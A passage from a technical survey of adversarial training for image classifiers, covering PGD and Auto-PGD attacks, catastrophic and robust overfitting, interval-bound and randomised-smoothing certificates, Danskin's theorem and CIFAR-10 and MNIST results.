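The evidence is limited partly by the sampling. If a higher peak attracts the runs that start in a fraction p of the box, 10⁵ random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The experiment can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, peaks that attract more than about 3 in 100,000 starts. But in 3,072 dimensions, a box half as wide as the permitted one in every direction fills only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of the permitted volume, so random restarts will find a narrow peak only if the gradient leads to it from far away. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, and claimed only that first-order methods have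 trouble finding them.

### The first-order adversary

From this observation, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order adversary, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradient, will find significantly better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every first-order attack, including those not yet devised. They considered the class of first-order attacks broad enough for practical purposes, since almost all deep learning relies on first-order optimisation.

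Mądry and colleagues compared the idea with modern cryptography, which requires a system to withstand only attackers limited to polynomial computing time. The comparison holds only in part. A cryptographic proof covers every algorithm that runs within the time limit, if some well-studied problem is as hard as people believe. Mądry and colleagues limited the attacker's information instead of the computing time, and they relied on experiments to argue that PGD is the best attack in its class.

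Deng, He and colleagues (2020) supplied a small part of the missing theory in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, where they proved that projected gradient ascent reaches a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps with high probability. Their proof covers a two-layer network with a quadratic loss, and it does not show that the local maximum is close to the global one, as the conjecture requires.

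### Auto-PGD and the fate of the conjecture

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that PGD is often much weaker than a gradient attack can be. They attributed this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

In the single-pixel example, PGD with a fixed step keeps alternating between 2 and 4 and never reaches the peak at 3. A smaller step would reach it but would explore less of the permitted set in the same number of iterations. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, so one can't judge an attack's strength by its number of iterations.

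Their remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and adds momentum, so each update keeps a quarter of the previous movement. The user chooses only the number of iterations. With a budget of 100, Auto-PGD checks whether to halve the step at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. In the single-pixel example, halving the step from 2 to 1 takes the search from 2 to the peak at 3.

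Cross-entropy fails because its gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein replaced it with a ratio of differences between the network's scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the most successful setting of ordinary PGD, with momentum, left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD reduced this to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with the new loss, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss.

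Croce and Hein also attacked the networks of Mądry and colleagues with a combination of four attacks that they called AutoAttack. The first two are the two versions of Auto-PGD. The third also uses gradients, and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help.

| Accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' networks | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
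|---|---|---|
| Earlier reported figure | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four attacks together | 44.04% | 88.50% |

The conjecture has held up fairly well for these networks, since better gradient attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by only about three points. But it doesn't hold for every network that scores well against PGD. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Zhang and Xu, Auto-PGD left 71.40% accuracy with cross-entropy and 37.54% with the new loss. Both attacks use only gradients, so a network that withstands one first-order attack may not withstand another. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that training against PGD gives real protection against other gradient attacks.

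The MNIST column shows a different weakness. The most effective single attack there was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Mądry and colleagues had expected robustness to be stronger against attackers without gradients, because such attackers have less information. They do have less, since anyone with the gradients can also run Square Attack, but algorithms that use gradients don't necessarily find the highest loss.

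Even the newer attacks stop without checking whether they have converged. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) recorded the iteration at which Auto-PGD found its best loss on each of 88 CIFAR-10 images. That iteration varied widely between images and often came after AutoAttack's default limit, and even 500 iterations were sometimes too few. They propose a solver that estimates how close its answer is to a stationary point, where no small permitted move raises the loss to first order. This estimate can show that a search ended too early, but not whether there is a higher peak elsewhere in S.

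### What a weak attack does to training

A weak attack does more harm in training than in testing, because training adapts the network to the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8 and then attacked it with FGSM and PGD.

| Training of the wide network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

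The FGSM-trained network classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explained this as label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and it produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them. The network misclassified every image attacked with PGD, while a PGD-trained network of the same design classified 45.8% correctly. They also found that for smaller ε, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be a reasonable attack to train on.

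PGD examples made on a separately trained copy of the FGSM-trained network also reduced the original's accuracy to 0.0%, whereas examples made on an ordinary wide network left it at 56.5%. The two FGSM-trained networks, which started from different random weights, therefore had much the same weaknesses, and an attacker could exploit them without access to the target.

### Catastrophic overfitting

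One-step training remained attractive because it takes less computation. Training with seven PGD steps takes eight gradient computations per batch, one for each step and one to update the parameters, while FGSM training takes two. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made FGSM training work by adding a random start and choosing a suitable step size. They also named its typical failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0% on the training data. To limit the damage, they measured PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopped when it fell.

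Later work showed that the random start mostly postpones the failure. Jia, Zhang and colleagues found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) that it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At the larger budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) 22.24% accuracy under PGD after training with a random start, compared with 30.65% after PGD training.

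Wong, Rice and Kolter had suggested that the random start helps by making the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered the simpler explanation that it shortens the perturbation. Suppose the start is uniform in the box and the step is ε. Half of the pixels start with an offset in the same direction as the step, and these end at the full budget. The other half end between 0 and ε. The perturbation's typical ℓ2 length is then about 18% less than for FGSM, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. They also found that the collapse returns when the step is too large, which supports this explanation.

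*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit of the random start to helping training recover from collapse. In its experiments, a network trained without the random start, but with a few batches of PGD whenever collapse began, collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. Ordinary training with a random start failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. The two explanations are compatible, since a more accurate linear approximation also gives training a better chance of finding a useful attack direction again.

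Pan (2026) gives the most detailed account of the collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 image network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and saved its weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM was moving images in directions unrelated to those that raise the loss.

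Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout the event. He then measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The FGSM training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The FGSM loss is a lower bound on the adversarial loss ρ(θ). Along this line the bound barely changed while ρ(θ) rose steeply, so gradient descent on the bound does not steer the weights back towards robustness.

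A slightly stronger attack would not have revealed the problem either. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% during the collapse. This is gradient masking, which training produced here without any unusual component in the network.

### Remedies of 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies by what they change, such as the random noise in the attack, the loss (by adding a penalty), or the size of the attack step. Recent proposals differ mainly in their assumptions about the cause.

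Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which work against the aim of the inner maximisation. The FGSM step to δ = 8 in the single-pixel example produced one, since it lowered the loss. Training on such examples distorts the decision boundary further and so produces more of them. Lin found that penalising them can prevent the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that makes a tampered model give a particular answer. The network learns to respond to the perturbation itself, and the proposed remedies steer it back to the content of the image.

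You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the one-step attack and change the loss. Write f(x) for the network's list of scores and d for f(x+δ) − f(x), the change that the attack causes in them. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores and curves by a limited amount, so

$$L(f(x+\delta)) \;\le\; L(f(x)) + d\cdot\nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac14\|d\|_2^2$$

You and Lee minimise the right-hand side. Its last term penalises any large change in the scores, even one that does little harm to the answer. They report that this improves the robustness of several fast methods and smooths the loss around each image. The name can mislead, because the inequality bounds the loss only at the δ that the attack found. The attack may have missed a worse δ, so the inequality gives no upper bound on the maximum over S.

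Pan's own remedy measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method resets the weights to their running average. Pan combined this rule with a loss that penalises differences between the scores on clean and attacked images. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without the resets, and none of four collapsed with them. The networks trained with resets kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging, which took roughly twice as long.

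The result is promising but rests on few runs. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The threshold also matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset an epoch too late, and the network finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. The resets also fail for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. The method still needs a multi-step attack, since it uses PGD as a monitor, much as Wong, Rice and Kolter did with early stopping.

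### Interval bounds on a small network

Even a strong attack provides no proof that it has found the maximum. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead bounds the maximum from above. It replaces each input value with the range of values the attacker can give it, then propagates these ranges through the network layer by layer to compute a range guaranteed to contain every possible output.

If each input to a linear layer with weights W and offset b lies within r of a centre c, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This is the same worst case as for the linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack. Most image networks follow their linear layers with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

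Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1-h_2-0.7$$

Here m is the margin by which the correct label outscores the only other label, so the prediction is correct when m is positive.

| Quantity | Clean value | Range for ε = 0.05 | Range for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
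| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| h₁ | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| m | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

For ε = 0.05 the margin is at least 0.1, which is a certificate that no permitted change alters the answer. For ε = 0.1 the lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so IBP gives no certificate.

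The network is robust for ε = 0.1, even though IBP gives a lower bound of −0.1. IBP got that bound by combining the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no single input has both. Splitting the problem at the ReLU whose input may have either sign gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, both units pass their inputs through unchanged, the x₁ terms cancel and m = 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ is zero, h₁ is at least 0.9 and m is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the answer is certified.

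Modern verification programs, such as the α,β-CROWN library that Melis and colleagues use, compute quick bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. With k undecided ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ cases, which explains the exponential running time.

The bounds on the margin give bounds on the loss. For ε = 0.1, the true worst margin of 0.1 gives a cross-entropy of 0.64. An attack that stops halfway, at x₂ = 0.45, finds a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60, which is below the true maximum. IBP's margin of −0.1 gives a loss of 0.74, which is above it.

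For accuracy, the order is reversed. A correct answer with a certificate holds under every permitted change, and an answer that holds under every permitted change also survives any particular attack. Over a set of test inputs, therefore,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any attack}$$

A stronger attack can only lower the measured accuracy under attack, and a better verifier can only raise the certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so when they are equal, it is known exactly for those inputs. All three figures must refer to the same model, inputs and perturbation set S.

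### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds loosen with every layer, so they work poorly on large networks trained without them. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier that runs the network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose the network gives label A with probability p_A under the noise, and the next most likely label with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change under any perturbation whose ℓ2 length is less than

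$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If only two labels matter, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof bounds how far p_A can fall as the input moves, without relying on the network's structure. The noise is Gaussian and centred on the input, and the region labelled A has probability p_A under it. Of all regions with that probability, the one whose probability falls most when the input moves by δ is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. In that worst case the probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

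With σ = 0.25, for inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. With p_A = 0.99 it is 0.58. In practice one has to estimate p_A by sampling. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get label A, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.69. The certificate therefore holds with a stated confidence and requires many runs of the network for each input. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier.

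It also applies to the ℓ2 norm, which matters when comparing results. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 includes all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to a size of about 1.5/255.

### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

In certified training, the outer minimisation uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The basic version minimises the IBP loss. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, combines this with adversarial training. They first train a teacher network on PGD examples. They then train a second network of the same design so that its probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on clean ones. An added IBP term keeps the second network's interval bounds tight.

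These are their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, all for a seven-layer convolutional network:

| Budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT network lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's lies between about 0% and 41.99%. The teacher's lower bound is so low because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even though Melis and colleagues gave it 1,000 seconds for each. Although nobody can prove it, the teacher may well be the more robust of the two networks.

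Making a network certifiable greatly reduces its accuracy. At 8/255, the AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower than its teacher's. The highest certified accuracy in their comparison at this budget is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network whose design prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change in an input. Networks without certificates do considerably better under attack. Pan's one-step training reached 50.45% with a ResNet-18, and as early as 2020, Croce and Hein measured 59.53% under AutoAttack for a network that Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional data. These networks differ in size and training data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of certification.

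On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has nearly closed. The AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 93.98% and an accuracy of 94.64% under AutoAttack. Even its certified accuracy is higher than the 88.50% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieves under AutoAttack.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Networks trained with tighter relaxations consistently do worse than networks trained with IBP, even though a tighter upper bound is closer to the loss that the defender wants to minimise. Melis and colleagues cite two findings that help to explain this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are tight, while training with other relaxations does not.

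The small network above shows how this can happen. IBP's lower bound on the margin was too low there because x₁ affected both hidden units and its effects cancelled in the margin. A network that computes ReLU(2x₂) − 0.7 gives the same margin whenever x₁ is at least x₂, but it doesn't use x₁, so there is nothing to cancel. For ε = 0.1, IBP gives this network a lower bound of 0.1, which is exact. Minimising the IBP loss therefore favours the second network. A tighter method already gives an exact bound for the first, so training with it doesn't favour the second. How loose a bound is on a fixed network therefore doesn't determine how loose it will be on the network that training produces.

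The same pressure explains the loss of accuracy, because it rules out many useful functions along with the ones that are hard to verify. Plain IBP training at 2/255 gives 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, well below AD-CERT on both counts. Recent methods therefore combine the two sides in one objective:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{loss under attack}\;+\;\alpha\times\text{IBP loss},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

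Here α is a weight, unrelated to PGD's step size. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives plain IBP training. For values in between, the loss may be higher or lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value during training does not prove that the network is robust. A guarantee requires a verifier, which checks the trained network one input at a time.

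## Solving the outer minimisation: gradients, capacity and results

Adversarial training handles the outer minimisation with the same stochastic gradient descent as ordinary training, except that an attack runs before every update. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, sets out one round of the loop:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled training images.
2. For each image x, run an attack such as PGD against the current parameters θ, to find a permitted change δ\* that gives a high loss.
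3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ\* with respect to θ, holding δ\* fixed.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and move θ a small step against the average.

Training should reduce the highest loss over S. The δ that produces this loss depends on θ and may shift as soon as θ changes, but step 3 relies on the assumption that δ\* can be treated as a constant.

### Danskin's theorem

A theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s says when this is legitimate. For a single training example, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x+δ, y) and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. The theorem requires S to be closed and bounded, and the gradient of g with respect to θ to exist and vary continuously with θ and δ. The rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is then

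$$\phi'(\theta; h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where S\*(θ) is the set of all maximisers, meaning every δ that attains the highest loss. If there is only one maximiser δ\*, the gradient of φ is simply the gradient of g at δ\*, which is what step 3 computes.

Suppose g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −2 and 2. When θ is also in that range, the worst δ equals θ, so the maximum of g over δ is φ(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope 1 at θ = 1. Holding δ fixed at 1, its worst value for θ = 1, and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 1. The shift in the worst δ as θ changes doesn't affect the slope because g is flat in δ at its maximum.

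Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because a ReLU has a kink at zero, where its gradient doesn't exist. Mądry and colleagues argue that such points have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. Liang and colleagues use a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks, but this version still needs at least one global maximiser, and PGD may return only a local one. Liang and colleagues also show that using the wrong point can produce a gradient of zero, which stops training.

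Mądry and colleagues addressed the problem of local maxima by considering a smaller set S′ on which the local maximum is the global one. The theorem then applies to an attacker restricted to S′, so training makes progress against that weaker attacker, but the argument doesn't cover the rest of S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact attack and relies instead on the good results in practice. The theorem is still the usual justification for PGD training, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduce the method with it in the supplement to *Robust Alignment*.

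### The faulty corollary

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves Mądry and colleagues' Corollary A.2, which is stronger than the theorem, with a counterexample. The corollary states that for any maximiser, unique or not, a small step against its gradient lowers φ, provided the gradient isn't zero.

The proof of the corollary sets h equal to the gradient of g at the chosen maximiser. Danskin's formula gives φ′(θ; h) as the largest value of h·∇g over all maximisers, so it is at least h·h, which is positive, and φ does rise along h. Mądry and colleagues concluded that φ falls along −h, which would follow if φ were differentiable. But with several maximisers, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions. Cevher's example is the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ| and rises in both directions from zero.

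Putting −h into Danskin's formula shows that a step along −h lowers φ only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every maximiser, including those the attack didn't find.

A function of two parameters shows how the corollary can fail even where a good direction exists. Let g = θ₁ + 2δθ₂ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst case is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. At the origin, g is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2).

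| Step from the origin | New θ | g at δ = 1 | g at δ = −1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t times (−1, −2), against the gradient at δ = 1 | (−t, −2t) | −5t | 3t | 3t |
| t times (−1, 0) | (−t, 0) | −t | −t | −t |

The first step lowers the loss on the adversarial example used in training but raises it on another by 3t. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, since the worst-case loss rises for every positive t. For a general maximiser δ, the step changes the worst-case loss by (4|δ| − 1)t, so it lowers that loss only if |δ| is below 1/4. PGD would do badly here because the gradient with respect to δ is 2θ₂, which is zero at the origin. PGD therefore stays at its random starting point, and three in four starting points give a step that raises the worst-case loss.

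In this example, the next step reverses the increase in the worst-case loss. After the bad step, θ is (−t, −2t) and the only maximiser is δ = −1, with gradient (1, −2). Another step of the same size leads to (−2t, 0), where the worst-case loss is −2t. Two steps along (−1, 0) would have reached the same point. The example is convex in θ, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that for convex problems the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient. Methods that follow subgradients can converge even though single steps go uphill. A network's loss isn't convex in θ, so this doesn't guarantee convergence in real training, but it suggests why an occasional uphill step needn't make training fail.

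The counterexample also needs exact ties between maximisers. In his seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, argues that maximisers are typically not unique, citing the pattern of scattered maxima with similar losses that Mądry and colleagues had found. Similar losses need not be equal, though, and if one peak is slightly higher than the rest, its gradient gives a valid descent direction for a small enough step. But training takes steps of a fixed size, which can be too large. At θ = (0, 0.01) in the example, δ = 1 is the only maximiser, yet a step with t = 0.1 raises the worst case from 0.02 to 0.28.

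### A corrected descent direction

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), uses several adversarial examples for each update. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, it computes the gradient for each example and finds the weighted average of these gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the two-parameter example, weighting the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) equally gives (1, 0). The good step in the table moves in the opposite direction to this average.

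On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and that robustness rose faster early in training. They saw the faster rise in networks with smooth activations, which lack the ReLU's kink, and without batch normalisation. They acknowledged that PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. Most image networks have both. DDi also has to find many adversarial examples and compute a gradient at each, where PGD training uses one. Cevher told his students that the lack of a descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

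The standard loop therefore lacks a proof, but it has worked in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Proofs that the whole procedure works exist only for much simpler cases. Mianjy and Arora's *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* bounds the number of iterations for two-layer networks of any width on linearly separable data, but its proof requires changing the loss used in the attack. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that even the training loss may fail to converge, because updates on different batches can make the parameters cycle.

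### What PGD training achieved in 2017

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. (A convolutional filter applies the same few weights at every position in an image.) After ordinary training it classified 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet ten times wider than the standard version. These are the accuracies after PGD training:

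| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts on MNIST, 20 steps on CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Both networks kept most of this robustness under the later, stronger AutoAttack, more than earlier defences had kept. Mądry and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

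The MNIST network was robust partly because MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white. In training, it learned to use only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight, so each one scaled the image and cut off everything below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a black pixel that the attacker raises to 0.3 still counts as black. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand and trained it in the ordinary way, PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds may also explain why the gradient-free Square Attack later beat PGD on the original network. A filter's output is constant below its threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow for those pixels.

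### Why the attainable value depends on capacity

Even a perfect optimiser can only find the best function the network can represent. A robust classifier has to give the same label to every point in a box around each input, which can require a more complicated decision boundary than labelling the inputs alone.

Three points lie in the plane, with (0, 0) and (2, 2) labelled plus and (2, 0) labelled minus. The line x₂ = x₁ − 1 classifies all three correctly, and each is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from it, which is the largest margin possible for a line. With ε = 0.8, the attacker can therefore defeat any linear classifier on at least one point. The boxes around the points still don't overlap, because points with different labels are 2 apart. A classifier that answers minus only when x₁ > 1 and x₂ < 1 is correct throughout all three boxes. Its boundary has a corner, which a linear model can't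 produce but a network with a few ReLUs can.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by repeatedly doubling the size of a tiny network that started with convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and 64 hidden units. The small networks had good accuracy on clean images after ordinary training, but after PGD training they predicted the same digit for every image.

The objective itself can favour this collapse. A network that assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten digits, whatever the image, has a loss of log 10, about 2.3, which an attacker can't change. If a network classifies a clean image correctly but an attacker can lower the correct digit's probability to 0.01, its adversarial loss on that image is 4.6. A small network that can't bring its average adversarial loss below 2.3 therefore does best by ignoring the image. Training reached a lower adversarial loss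 as capacity grew.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared the wide network with the original, narrower ResNet:

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | 20-step PGD, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 92.7% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy to the PGD-trained network but only 2.1 points under attack, so limited capacity alone does not explain why robust accuracy stayed below 50%. PGD training also lowered clean accuracy less in the wide network (7.9 points) than in the narrow one (13.3 points).

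### Robust overfitting

A second limit is that the loop uses only a fixed training set. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to robust overfitting, in which, beyond some point in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list it among the failings of the standard method.

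Cevher's lecture compares the best and last versions of a CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD. Accuracy under the same attack fell from 46.74% to 39.90%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 83.71% to 83.21%, and so would not have revealed the problem. Under Auto-PGD, accuracy fell less, from 44.36% to 42.62%. But the last network was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, so Auto-PGD must have missed adversarial examples that PGD found, and the larger drop is probably closer to the truth.

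The training attack still works here, unlike in the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training, but the network's robustness to it on the training images doesn't carry over to new ones. The usual precaution is to keep the version with the best robust accuracy on held-out images instead of the last, as Pan did. Robey and colleagues' method BETA, which gives the attacker a different loss from the defender, lost only 0.28 points between its best and last versions with ten attack steps.

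Theory suggests that robustness needs more data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a model, which Wang and colleagues reuse, with two classes centred on opposite points θ\* and −θ\* in d dimensions. Each class has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around its centre. θ\* has length √d, so its coordinates are around 1 in size, and σ may be as large as d^(1/4)/32. A single labelled example is then enough to learn a linear classifier with high clean accuracy.

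If the weights are set to the average of n examples, each multiplied by its label, every weight has an error of about σ/√n. On clean inputs these errors have random signs and largely cancel out. An ℓ∞ attacker can make them add up, which reduces a margin of about d by roughly εdσ/√n. To keep this reduction a fixed share of the margin as d grows, n has to grow in proportion to σ², which is proportional to √d at the largest permitted σ. Wang and colleagues prove that on the order of √d unlabelled examples can close the gap between clean and robust performance in this model.

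### Gains from generated data and scale

Progress on CIFAR-10 since 2017 fits this explanation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% under this test. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) reached 70.69%, the highest among the ten leaderboard networks that *Auto-ART* (2026) tested.

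According to a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, the 2023 network had a clean accuracy of 93.25%. Its training used an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number in the original training set. They came from a diffusion model, which learns to generate new images resembling its training data. The best network in that copy, also from 2023, reached 71.07% robust accuracy with a modified architecture and the same amount of synthetic data. The copy is a few years old, so this may no longer be the record.

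Better training methods alone have produced smaller gains. In 2026, Pan reached 50.45% with a ResNet-18 and no extra data, about six points above the 2017 network and about 20 below the 2023 one. The networks differ in both size and data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the 2023 method still ranks first on RobustBench, with only 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. A version with an added component had scored 44.78%, but an attack that approximated that component's gradient reduced this to 42.25%.

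### Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

Nearly every robust network is less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. Researchers disagree about whether the data make this unavoidable or whether better training could remove the difference.

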